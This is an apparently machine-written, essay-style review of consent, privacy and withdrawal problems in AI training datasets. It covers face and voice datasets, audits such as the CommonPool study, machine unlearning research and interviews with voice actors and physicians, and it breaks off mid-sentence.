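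IBM drew on the same Yahoo collection for Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million pictures that it released to researchers in January 2019. IBM added measurements of facial features, skin colour and estimates of age and sex. Six weeks later NBC News told photographers that their pictures were in the dataset. One photographer, who had several hundred pictures in it, said the people in them did not know. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but it had not published a list, so people had to send links without knowing which pictures IBM held.

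IBM had a good reason to build its Diversity in Faces dataset, because face software made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin. Raji and Fried warn that the search for diversity can itself lead to privacy violations, and IBM's dataset is a clear example. Sony's FHIBE later served a similar purpose with its subjects' consent, though with about one-hundredth as many pictures.

In all three cases, the subjects learned from journalists that their photographs were in the datasets. The uploaders had chosen the Creative Commons licences on the Flickr photographs, so the licences did not show that the people pictured, such as children or wedding guests, had consented. Lawsuits followed, and copies of withdrawn datasets stayed in circulation.

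### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool, the table of 12.8 billion links to web images described earlier, is about a thousand times larger than MS-Celeb-1M, and nobody chose its pictures for their faces. To find out what personal information it contained, Hong and colleagues downloaded its smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1 per cent), in April 2025 using the default settings. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They checked the remaining images using software that reads text in pictures, keyword searches, and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so they counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

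The auditors found legible credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. In 142 entries, a full name appeared with the person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and all but three of those pictures showed a face. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, so a parent may well have agreed to the article. Cameras had also attached exact coordinates to some files, occasionally with the owner's full name.

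The team counted CVs cautiously. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" produced 3,634 images that they could download. After they removed templates, obvious fakes and illegible pages, 805 remained. They counted only the 168 CVs in which they could match at least three details, such as a middle name, employer or university, to a public profile or news item about the same person. Some listed home addresses, disabilities or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so the estimate for the whole is around 168,000. The true figure is probably higher because many applicants have no public profile.

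CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default. To test this, researchers ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images, and in 1,445 of them it reported a face where CommonPool's own detector had found none. On inspection, 854 of these contained human faces, and the rest were drawings or mistakes.

| What the team counted | Found | Estimate for all 12.8 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
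| CVs matched to a person with a public online presence | 168 in 12.8 million | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces, none of them blurred | 854 in 100,000 | 100 million to 119 million |
| Images from sites certified under US children's privacy rules | 315 in 12.8 million | 272,000 to 358,000 |

The middle row is the most quoted and needs the most careful reading. Most of the missed faces are smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise, so the number of identifiable people is much lower than 100 million. But the estimate leaves out pictures in which the blurring caught one face and missed another, and any user can switch the blurring off. In the last row, only 14 of the 315 images showed a child's face, and many others presumably showed toys or cartoons. All the estimates count images, so one person may appear several times. The text searches covered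 mainly English.

Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, conclude that CommonPool contains personal data under the GDPR even though its pictures were publicly available online. Its academic makers may fall outside some laws, they say, but a company that downloads it can take on duties of its own, such as informing people and answering requests for deletion. Without consent, a European user would have to rely on legitimate interests, which they think may not outweigh the interests of the people pictured, who could not have expected this use. Health data and other sensitive categories need explicit consent or a narrow exception. They also conclude that blurring does not remove these duties while names remain in captions and faces remain visible.

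In California and Oregon, the argument depends on an exemption for "publicly available" information. Both laws require a company to have a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made the information public. The researchers argue that a company that copies billions of items automatically cannot have one, because nobody has checked where each item came from. They accept that some of CommonPool, such as news pictures, probably qualifies for the exemption. They ask state attorneys general to enforce the existing laws, and want legislatures to exclude indiscriminate scraping from the exemption unless the company can show that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse.

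This is a legal argument, not a ruling. It is very strong for a passport or a leaked medical record and weaker for a portrait that someone posted on their own open website. It is harder to dispute the practical conclusion that a company holding billions of unlabelled pictures can hardly find one person's picture when that person asks to have it deleted.

### Refusals that scrapers missed

Some of the researchers returned to CommonPool to look for signs that anyone had objected. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images with English captions. Domains whose terms prohibit scraping supplied about 60 per cent of these images. Among images from sites whose robots.txt file named OpenAI's crawler, 93 per cent came from sites that barred it entirely. CommonPool's download script ignores such bans.

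Photographers also object through watermarks and copyright notices, but the people in the pictures have no comparable way to object. To learn what a person in a picture agreed to, an auditor must find the page where it appeared, but CommonPool lists only the address of the image file. Nearly half the images from the top 50 domains are stored on hosting or delivery services such as Amazon's, whose terms don't identify the original page. A child's portrait there could have come from a newspaper, a school or a family blog. Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset makers also publish the page address, which would take little effort.

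Publishing links instead of images also lets dataset makers shift responsibility to the websites that host the images. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of five billion links published by the German non-profit LAION. One of its makers replied that the hosting website was responsible, because LAION did not host the images.

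### Speech and video

Voices have had less scrutiny than faces. The best audit so far is by Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI, who wrote their checklist for it. They examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices, most of them cited more than ten times. The makers had scraped 30 per cent of the datasets' main material from the web, most often from YouTube, and had taken another 25 per cent from older datasets, most often LibriVox audiobooks. They had recorded 23 per cent directly and crowdsourced 11 per cent.

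Teams that recorded people themselves mostly produced datasets of up to ten hours, while scraped datasets dominate above 1,000 hours. The one large exception is Common Voice, for which volunteers have recorded more than 30,000 hours. It supports the team's view that scraping is not the only workable method, but its volunteers read sentences aloud. Natural conversation is much harder to collect from volunteers, and most makers extract it from video.

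The scoring was generous, since a dataset passed if its documents satisfied any one of the checklist's nine points on consent. Even so, the team found consent "conspicuously absent" from scraped datasets and from those built out of older ones. Only a few datasets, all directly recorded, had an independent ethics review. More than half the datasets came with a licence or some other statement on ownership, so documentation tends to cover what users may do with the files and omit what the speakers allowed. Hutiri and colleagues cite *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), a separate audit that included 95 speech datasets, as evidence that dataset licences often conflict with the terms of the original material.

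The audit covers documents, not recordings, so it cannot estimate how many speakers know they are in a dataset. It also reflects what researchers were citing in August 2024, and scraping has continued since. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) takes most of its audio from YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences, cut into pieces of 5 to 120 seconds, and adds audio files found through Common Crawl up to early 2026.

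### How researchers justify not asking

Many papers now include an ethics statement, and some explain why the team did not contact the people recorded. In *EgoSpeak*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts when a conversational agent should start speaking. They trained it partly on 414 YouTube videos (41 hours) from four channels of podcasts, interviews and casual talk. They write that they followed the principle of informed consent by choosing videos whose participants in all likelihood "have consented to be recorded and publicly shared". They published only the video identifiers, so a creator who deletes a video also removes it from the dataset.

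A podcast guest has probably agreed to be recorded and broadcast, but that isn't informed consent to training, since nobody told the guest about it. Only the channel owner can delete the recording. The team could have asked the four channels to contact their guests, so scale was not an obstacle here either. The team reported little or no gain from training for most of the models they tested. Even so, this paper would probably get a "yes" for mentioning consent on Hutiri and colleagues' checklist.

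In *JWSign* (2023), Gueuwou, Siake and colleagues present a dataset that links to 2,530 hours of Bible translations in 98 sign languages on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. They state that they did not contact all of the estimated 1,500 people depicted. They argue that this poses no risk to privacy because they do not distribute the videos, and because they train models only to turn signing into text, so nobody could recover a face from a model. They do not share the models either. They also wrote to the organisation's legal offices in New York and Switzerland for permission, but had received no reply when they published.

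The reasons hold for the team's own experiments but do not cover what other people do with the videos. The team supplies software that fetches them, and someone else could use them to train a model that generates signing. The reasons also do not cover how the team counted the signers. It ran face-recognition software on each video, turned each face into 128 numbers and grouped similar faces, which gave a count of 1,460 people. Nobody had asked these people about facial measurements. The team had a serious purpose, since most research on sign-language translation concerns a few languages from rich countries, but it could have contacted the signers through the one organisation they all worked for. Scraped footage of interpreters raises similar problems.

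Other teams rely on copyright law. *ParsVoice* (2025), a Persian dataset cut from audiobooks, cites a provision of Iranian law that permits quotation for scientific purposes, and offers removal on request. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish voice-cloning system, was trained partly on YouTube speech under Creative Commons terms. Its customers must state that they have a speaker's consent before they clone a voice, and for the highest-quality clones the speaker must also read a text live. These requirements did not apply to the YouTube speakers whose voices helped train the system.

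Some papers cite institutional rules or common practice when they use recordings without asking the people recorded. *Playing with Voices* (2025) uses YouTube recordings of role-playing games, for which the university required no ethics review. It publishes the links but asks other researchers to use only recordings whose creators have consented. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), on recognising voice actors in cloned speech, notes that the field's main benchmarks, including VoxCeleb, also lack individual consent. It compares its results with a public model reportedly trained on 6.95 million clips of video-game dialogue without the actors' agreement. It found no equivalent built with consent, and argues that a system meant to protect actors loses legitimacy if it relies on data used without their consent.

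At least one team rejects the reasoning from licences. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) cloned voices from existing datasets to train a model that tracks who is speaking. The researchers write that a dataset licence is not consent to generate new sentences in someone's voice, and that they did not ask the speakers. They therefore allow access to the synthetic audio only for approved, non-commercial research. Their statement is the most accurate of these about what the speakers agreed to, although they still cloned the voices.

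### Does public posting imply permission?

Most of these justifications assume that someone who posts a recording publicly accepts that strangers will use it. There are good arguments for this. People may watch a public lecture, take notes and learn an accent from it without asking, and scholars have long studied published material on the same basis. Ethics boards often agree. The board at Hong and colleagues' university did not treat their audit as research on human subjects, although it involved looking at strangers' CVs. Training also uses each recording only slightly, and for many languages published video is the only large source of data.

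The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A job applicant who posts a CV for recruiters has not offered it to software developers. Legal scholars add the idea of practical obscurity, the protection people get when information about them is technically open but scattered and hard to find. Scraping removes that protection by gathering the information in one place. Hong and colleagues apply both ideas to CommonPool and note that many of its CVs and faces were online before 2022, when few people could have foreseen their use in AI training.

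The two sides differ mainly over whose expectations count and when. If current expectations decide the matter, the reply becomes weaker every year, since most people who post a video in 2026 have heard that AI companies collect such material. Companies would then gain permission by collecting without it for long enough. Using expectations at the time of posting avoids that result but helps only people who posted early. Search engines also pose a problem for the reply, because they copy the web without asking and few people object. The best answer is that a search engine sends visitors to the original page and drops the page after its owner removes it, whereas a model keeps what it learned.

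Whatever the outcome of that dispute, the argument from public posting applies only to the person who posted. It fits a lecturer who uploads their own talk, particularly if the model only transcribes speech, though even the lecturer did not clearly agree to a digital replica. The podcast guest, the child on Flickr and the patient in a leaked record did not post the material themselves, and a scraper cannot tell who did.

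### What auditors cannot reach

Auditors need access to a dataset, and companies rarely provide it. Outsiders know that DeepFace was trained on four million Facebook pictures because Facebook described them in a paper, but they could not inspect the pictures. Stability AI and Google disclosed that they had trained image generators on parts of LAION-5B, but most developers now disclose much less. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers should evaluate speech generators, criticises reports that describe their training recordings only as "in-house data", which could mean studio recordings of paid actors or copied podcasts.

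Hong and colleagues found messages on CommonPool's GitHub page from people who were downloading it for a company, but could not tell whether the companies wanted it for research or for products. They also acknowledge that audits may encourage secrecy, since a team that publishes its data invites criticism that competitors avoid by keeping theirs private. The European Union and California now require developers of many AI models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary may list YouTube as a source, but an auditor cannot use it to sample the data or check whether a particular speaker is included.

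People who search a public dataset may find their own face or voice in it, but those who find nothing learn very little, because a recording of them may still be in a collection that no outsider can search.

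## What happens to recordings after they are shared

People who find their recordings in a dataset can ask its makers to remove them, and people who signed a consent form can often withdraw their consent. Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many public datasets and models, doubts that either step achieves much once a recording has been used to train a model. Pistilli argues this in the essay *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), and *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) develops the argument at length.

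### The argument from scope, time and pressure

People who agree to AI training cannot foresee what a model will do with their recordings. Pistilli gives the example of an actor who records an audiobook and whose voice a model later uses for political endorsements or financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that no consent form could disclose all of a generative model's endless possible outputs, and they doubt that consent to AI training can be specific in the GDPR's sense.

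That is true of individual outputs, but informed consent has never required a list of every consequence. A surgeon describes the kind of operation and its main risks, not every possible course of recovery. A consent form could likewise distinguish software that transcribes speech from software that generates it, and state whether the developer may sell either. The actor could then make a reasonable decision. The argument is much stronger against forms that permit any use, and against uses nobody had thought of when the person signed.

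The second difficulty is time. A medical procedure ends, whereas developers may keep a model for years, adjust it, build other models from it and train new ones on its output. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that withdrawing consent later has little effect because nobody can readily remove one recording's influence from a model's parameters. They overstate the problem when they add that even retraining may leave residual effects. A model trained from scratch without a recording has learned nothing from it, unless the new training data include output from the old model.

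The usual obstacle to removing a recording from a trained model is the expense of retraining the model. In 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, advised developers who still have their training data to retrain their models periodically, where this is not disproportionate, so that deletion requests take effect. Pistilli and Trevelin object that frequent retraining takes a lot of money and energy, and that many open models have no commercial backer to pay for it.

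A separate complaint is that people are pressured to agree. Pistilli criticises take-it-or-leave-it terms and cites a 2019 decision in which Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by forcing users to accept extensive data collection. Pistilli and Trevelin use "manufactured consent" to mean formal agreement by people who have no real power to refuse. This complaint has little force against a voluntary project such as NVIDIA's sign dictionary, but much more when an employer provides the consent form. A clearer form does not help employees who understand the terms but have no alternative.

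Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who consent help build systems that later limit their choices. They cite the US retailer Target, which inferred from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant and sent advertisements to her home. But a model trained entirely on other people's purchases could have made the same inference, so withholding her data from training would not have protected her. The example supports rules on what companies may infer, but it does not show that anyone's consent was defective.

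### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Several makers of face datasets have tried to withdraw them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines three datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild was still available, but Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a collection of video of people on the Duke University campus, had disappeared from their official websites in 2019. The paper lists 41 derivatives, which are either datasets that reuse or relabel the original images or families of models trained on them. One researcher also checked a sample of 946 papers that cited the originals or derivatives to see whether each had used the data or only mentioned it.

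In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times in 2020, and DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times. Multiplying by five gives about 270 and 365 uses that year, the first full year after the datasets were withdrawn. These are minimum figures, because the team that sampled the papers kept finding derivatives that were not on its list. The figures also leave out use by companies that did not publish.

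Copies explain much of the continued use of withdrawn datasets. MS-Celeb-1M remained on a file-sharing site and on the Internet Archive, and five derived datasets contained its images. A group at Imperial College London had prepared a cleaned version, along with trained models, for a 2019 competition. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used that version in its experiments after Microsoft had removed the original. The Princeton team found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but this mattered little because most papers had used derived datasets. An earlier count for the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, found that at least 116 of the 135 papers using the data had taken it from one.

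The makers also failed to tell users to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not through an official channel. The licences, including Microsoft's ban on redistribution, disappeared with the websites, so people who found a copy could not easily learn its terms.

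The study also supports the argument from scope. Peng and colleagues counted 21 of the 41 derivatives as making possible a new application that raised ethical concerns. One added masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that developers could train software to recognise people who had covered their faces. Others added labels for gender, race or "attractiveness". Commercial use of the unaltered dataset also grew. Before 2014, 3 of the 38 test results on its website came from commercial systems, but after 2016, 41 of 49 did. When the dataset was published in 2007, face recognition worked too poorly on everyday photographs to sell, so even a careful consent form would probably have described only academic research.

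Restrictions were lost most completely when the data was used to train models. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research use of MS-Celeb-1M, but of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it, three kept that condition and 18 had licences that permitted commercial use. One commenter on a discussion site wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences do not bind models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The team calls its evidence on commercial use anecdotal because it could see what the licences allowed but not who had sold a product.

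Later evidence is more mixed. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that MS-Celeb-1M was still available and that researchers had built new datasets from it to test whether software treats groups equally. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using it in December 2022, against the 21 from the Princeton study. Use may have declined, but the search relied on the dataset's name, so it could have missed projects that use a renamed derivative. In *Double Trouble?* (2024), Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues looked for duplicate faces in a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and published their results for others to use. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) tested how to make a model forget a person, using a cropped public copy of VGGFace2, another withdrawn dataset, with 3.31 million pictures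 of 9,131 people. None of these studies repeated the 2021 count, so the current scale of use is unknown.

In a more recent case, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, a retired engineer collected more than 2,900 pictures of children's faces from websites in 2019, labelled half of the children autistic, and posted the pictures on Kaggle, Google's site for shared datasets. Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022, but he put the files on Google Drive, and two other users posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle. At least 90 publications cite some version of the dataset. In late 2025 the publisher Springer Nature began retracting 38 of them and removing nearly all of their text, and it had finished most of this by March 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. One retraction notice in the journal Scientific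 Reports cites the lack of documented consent from the children or their parents, as well as doubts about the diagnoses. The copies on Kaggle disappeared only after a reporter asked about them.

Some critics of datasets oppose withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a scraped collection of 400 million captioned images, cites the Princeton results and calls closing a dataset "often a step backwards", because copies stay in use while auditors lose easy access. This is a good reason to keep an archive for auditors under strict conditions, but it does not justify leaving children's faces open to everyone.

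### One signer withdraws

The American Sign Language dataset SIGMA-ASL shows in more detail what a withdrawal can affect. Suppose one of the 20 people Xiao and colleagues recorded changes her mind a year after the public release. Participants each contributed between 4,132 and 5,766 of the 93,545 clips, with an average of about 4,677, or 5 per cent. The average participant performs about 29 of the roughly 585 clips of each sign.

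The team can still delete all of the participant's data from its own server, although its consent form promised deletion only before the public release. The paper numbers the participants from 1 to 20, so anyone who kept the list linking numbers to names could find her clips quickly. A full deletion would cover her video, depth images, radar signals, wrist sensor data and labels, and would leave about 88,868 clips in the dataset. The main drawback is that other researchers could no longer reproduce the published results exactly. The team may therefore want to keep the old version, which would still contain her data.

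A team that shares recordings cannot directly control the copies others download. It can post a notice and write to any users it knows, but it cannot write to people who downloaded the files anonymously. A licence could require users to delete a person's clips when notified, but the team would still have to trust them to do it.

When someone withdraws, her recordings are even harder to remove from derived datasets. Another group might reduce the videos to the positions of hands and faces, keep only the radar signals, or merge the clips with other sign datasets and renumber the people. Only that group can remove her from its version. This is easy if it kept the original file names. If not, someone would have to compare her recordings with thousands of clips, and a radar-only version doesn't show faces. Others may also have built on that version without knowing that she had withdrawn.

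The sure way to remove the effect of her clips from a trained model is to train it again on the other 19 people's clips. This would take about 95 per cent as much computation as the first training, which is practical for a small model that recognises 160 signs. Accuracy would probably change little, since the others performed the same signs. A company that had mixed her 4,677 clips into a far larger collection would have to repeat almost the whole training run to remove them.

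Developers can reduce the retraining needed after someone withdraws if they plan for it. In a method called SISA, they split the data into groups, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. With five groups of four signers, one signer's withdrawal would mean retraining only one of the five models. With one signer per group, the team could discard that signer's model, but each remaining model would have learned from a single person and would probably do badly with new people. This method doesn't affect models that others have trained on their own copies of the recordings.

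### Machine unlearning

Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been used, with less computation than retraining it from scratch. Retraining without the withdrawn data is called "exact" unlearning and is the standard of comparison. Approximate methods adjust the existing model. For example, developers can continue training it on the remaining data, or reverse the training step for the withdrawn data so that the model performs worse on it.

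For voices, even the exact method may not give people what they want. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained VoiceBox, a system that can imitate a voice from a three-second sample, on 50,000 hours of English speech and then tried to make it forget ten speakers. They measured how closely the generated voice resembled the speaker in the sample, on a scale where two different real people score about 0.17. They also counted the words that speech recognition software got wrong, to check that the speech was still intelligible.

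| Version of the model | Similarity to the ten withdrawn speakers | Word errors in their sentences | Similarity to speakers outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 |
| Pushed away from its old output | 0.179 | 47.2% | 0.408 |
| Taught to answer in random voices | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 |

Retraining the model without the ten speakers barely changed how closely it could imitate them, because it imitates strangers nearly as well as people in its training data. Withdrawing from the training data therefore gives a speaker very little protection against a digital replica. Training the model away from its old output reduced the resemblance, but mainly because the model produced noise.

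Without a voice sample to imitate, the system reads text in a random voice. The researchers' own method trains it to do the same when given a sample from any of the ten speakers, and to keep imitating everyone else. After this training, its output resembled those speakers only as much as two unrelated people's voices resemble each other. The speech stayed clear, and listeners' average similarity rating dropped from 4.44 to 1.28. In a separate test, the method also prevented imitation of a speaker who had never been in the training data.

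Unlike simple deletion, blocking a voice requires recordings of the person to teach the model whom to refuse, about 15 minutes each in this experiment. People who want to be forgotten must therefore let the company go on using their voice for that purpose. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the block could affect others who sound similar. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, avoid retraining by suppressing the features that identify a speaker while the system generates speech. They report success with voices both inside and outside the training data. Their approach suits a company that runs the system on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the model could run it without the safeguard.

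Face researchers use "forgetting" to mean different things. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025), a model has forgotten someone when it can no longer use one picture of them to find others. *CURE* (2025) works with datasets without names, and groups similar faces automatically to guide the removal. Both approaches could help a person who wants to avoid recognition, but their goals are not quite the same as removing what the model learned from that person's pictures.

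*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) tested whether approximate methods remove the influence of withdrawn records on a model. The usual checks look at a model's output, for example by testing whether an attacker can tell which records were in the training data. *RULER* instead examined the numbers a model computes just before its answer. In experiments with ten tables of data, five methods passed the usual checks on average, but the numbers their models computed for the withdrawn records still differed slightly from those of a model retrained without them.

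They then trained a model to classify gender using 4,324 pictures of 158 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, and tried to remove all pictures of a few chosen people. Their measure ranks how closely a withdrawn picture resembles its nearest neighbour among the remaining pictures, as the model represents them. A score of 0.50 means the withdrawn picture blends in with the rest. Before removal, the score was 0.94 when the chosen people made up 1 per cent of the data and 0.73 when they made up 10 per cent. No method returned it to 0.50. Two left it between 0.70 and 0.91, another reduced it partially, and a fourth lowered it to 0.24 in the 1 per cent test, which makes the withdrawn pictures stand out in the opposite direction.

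The face result needs some caution. In the experiments with tables, even models retrained from scratch did not score exactly 0.50 on some datasets, so a higher score does not prove that a trace of the withdrawn data remains. For faces, the direct comparison with a retrained model showed a difference close to zero, with a lot of variation. Cosma and Finke found no way to exploit the small traces in the table experiments when outsiders can see only a model's answers, but they see a risk of re-identification when a company lets others use the model's internal representation of a face. A company that reports successful unlearning should therefore have to say which test it used. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models, which avoids the problem.

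### Remedies for later reuse

Tiered consent answers the objection about scope most directly, but the students in Madrid could choose only what to record, not how others would use it later. Choices about use must stay attached to the recordings each time they are shared. If 18 of 21 repositories dropped one restriction that covered a whole dataset, their owners would probably not have respected a different restriction for each person. Dataset makers can reduce this risk by publishing separate versions and leaving people who refused commercial use out of the commercial one. They should also state whether the limits cover models trained on the data. The Montreal Data License, a template that Peng and colleagues cite, lets them do this.

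Under broad consent, people agree to share their recordings without knowing how they will be used. Takaki and colleagues' signers had heard the risks beforehand and knew they were giving up control of their videos, but they did not know what others would do with them. In health research, a committee commonly reviews each new study done under broad consent. Nobody reviews each new use of recordings that the public can download, so the first decision has to be good enough for all later uses.

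There is very little evidence that renewable consent is used for AI datasets. Some teams, including SIGMA-ASL's and the Kenyan one, could contact at least some of the people they recorded. It is hard to decide what to do about people who don't reply. Removing them shrinks the dataset every time someone changes their number, but keeping them turns renewal into an opt-out.

Under gated access, users must identify themselves or apply before they get the files. Peng and colleagues recommend that users at least agree to terms, and that makers decide on access case by case where the risk is greater, as the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge, a research project, did. Gated access gives makers a list of people to notify when someone withdraws, which SIGMA-ASL's team may lack. But it controls only who gets the files from the makers. Microsoft banned redistribution of MS-Celeb-1M, yet the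 dataset still appeared on file-sharing sites. Gated access also takes work, and dataset creators told the Princeton team that the research community already undervalues what they do.

Consent records stay with shared data only if they are attached to it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard questionnaire to accompany each dataset, including a question about tasks the dataset should not be used for. Many teams now publish something similar, but a datasheet describes the whole collection and is on a web page that users may never revisit. Peng and colleagues found that none of 38 face datasets had a permanent identifier, and that only 6 of 60 papers gave a web address or similar information for the data they used. A code in each file name, linked to the permissions the recorded person gave, would be more useful. It would have let a group that merged SIGMA-ASL with other data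 find the clips of the signer who withdrew.

Technical methods can limit the number of copies of a recording or each person's influence on the model. Pistilli recommends federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices so that the recordings stay there, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one person. Federated learning leaves no central collection to leak, though the finished model remains. Differential privacy suits a company with millions of users, but it would work poorly for SIGMA-ASL, where the noise would have to hide a person who contributed a twentieth of the data.

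Removal lists tell users which files to delete, and makers can apply them to the dataset itself. *MONET* (2026), a dataset of captioned images that Jasper Research maintains on Hugging Face, shows their limits. According to its documentation, takedown updates apply only to the latest version, and older versions stay available so that researchers can reproduce results. Someone who asks for removal is therefore taken out of the version that new users get by default but remains in the earlier ones. Jasper could delete the files from every version and publish the number missing from each, which would make old results slightly harder to reproduce.

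## What recorded people understand and expect

Removal lists and tiered consent forms help only people who understood what they agreed to and later find out how their recordings were used. Voice actors are a good group to ask about both, because they regularly sign contracts for their work and sometimes hear the results on television.

### What voice actors signed and heard later

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professional voice actors in the United States. The actors had 4 to 20 years' experience and included freelancers, contract workers and people in full-time work. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered how the actors find jobs, audition, negotiate and deliver their files, and what they knew about synthetic voices. The researchers recruited the actors with an email about the risks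 of AI, which probably attracted people who already worried about those risks.

The actors sold their recordings for a session fee or a buyout, either for a fixed period or permanently. The man who recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant signed without a lawyer, in return for payment for one session and a yearly fee for not working for competitors. The contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". His daughter and a friend told him that the company had rented his voice to other firms, and for a while people kept asking whether he had done a hotel advertisement in Berlin. He has since negotiated better pay, but he says that because of the original deal he still earns far less than the woman who recorded the female voice. The release was probably valid, but he says that when he signed it he did not understand how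 the company would use his voice.

In other cases, a contract term never reached someone who needed to see it. An audiobook narrator described a clause allowing voice replication in an attachment that the publisher signs and the narrator does not see. Another actor's contract for a video game prohibited AI, but the developers never saw that clause and synthesised the voice. The restriction was not passed on between the parties to one job, much as Microsoft's conditions on MS-Celeb-1M were not passed on from one GitHub repository to the next.

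Auditions are riskier still, since actors usually send a sample before they have any agreement about its use. Five of the 20 actors said they had heard their audition recordings in released work, and others suspected it but had no way to check. Actors watch for clients who ask for unusually long samples. Some had considered inserting beeps to spoil the recording for cloning, but most rejected the idea because they might lose the job. Several attach a standard AI clause from NAVA, a voice actors' association. When one agent asked a client to confirm that it would not use the recording for AI, the client refused and the actor turned down the work. Few of the 20 had an agent, a lawyer or a union to negotiate AI terms for them, although unions have done so for some performers.

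The harms the actors found most disturbing came from strangers. Someone who modified a video game used AI to generate pornographic scenes in an actor's voice, and the actor heard about it from fans. A TikTok user cloned an actor's voice from a sample on the actor's website and made the clone say things the actor had never said. One woman came across a political commercial about gender in a voice that sounded like hers. Some actors also described fears, such as a scammer phoning a parent in a child's cloned voice.

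Sharma and colleagues list 16 incidents, but only about eight are distinct situations. Several entries seem to be duplicates, the scam calls are something people fear rather than something that happened, and one entry records only that contracts tend to omit AI clauses. Interviews can show that a harm happens and how it comes about, but not how common it is, so five actors in 20 reporting a harm does not mean that it affects a quarter of the profession. The interviews also offer little support for one of the researchers' main examples, unpaid volunteers whose voices end up in commercial tools. Sharma and colleagues open with LibriSpeech and treat this as a typical case, yet none of the 16 incidents is of that type. Nearly all of them involve a client, a publisher, a platform or someone online.

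### The six parts of PRAC3

Campaigners for creative workers had already agreed on the "three Cs" of consent, credit and compensation as what companies owe people whose work they train on. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, including after they left the company. The researchers found that people's decisions about consent change as the technology advances.

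PRAC3 keeps the three Cs (consent, credit and compensation) and adds privacy, reputation and accountability. Privacy here concerns the use of a voice to identify someone. One actor said that he and his colleagues had signed away the performance "and not the voice print", but anyone with a clean recording of the performance can compute a voiceprint from it or clone the voice. Even if an actor has consented, been credited and been paid in full, a clone of their voice could still pass a bank's voice check.

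Where a voice is used can affect the speaker's reputation. The three Cs (consent, credit and compensation) protect reputation poorly, and credit can make the harm worse, since speakers don't want their names on pornographic clones of their voices. A contract could prevent some of this harm by ruling out sexual or political uses, but it binds only the people who signed it, and the person who modified the game had not.

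Accountability means being able to trace a misuse and get a remedy. A file may pass through casting agents, platforms and studios before it reaches the final user, and one actor said he could verify a client's compliance only if he happened to catch the recording "in the wild". Accountability is the most useful of the three additions because actors cannot enforce the other five parts without finding out who used a recording.

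Sharma and colleagues use the six parts to sort incidents by what was at stake, who caused the harm and whether anyone could fix it. They do not specify what a company must do to satisfy each part, and they did not test whether actors who know the framework sign better contracts. They call the framework a conceptual tool, and at present it works best as a checklist for reading a contract.

### Recording patients

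Unlike actors, patients do not come to be recorded, and they may be ill, frightened or unable to follow an explanation. For *AI Consent Futures*, Wilcox, Brewer and Diaz (2023) interviewed 16 US physicians in primary, urgent or emergency care about this problem. They used design fiction, in which people respond to an invented object from the near future, in this case a consent process for an AI assistant that would record consultations, write up the notes and supply training data for language models. The physicians drew on their experience of asking real patients for consent.

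Most of them saw benefits, such as helping patients remember what the doctor had said, but made these conditional on things like near-perfect speech recognition. Their worries fell into eight classes, which Wilcox describes in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute:

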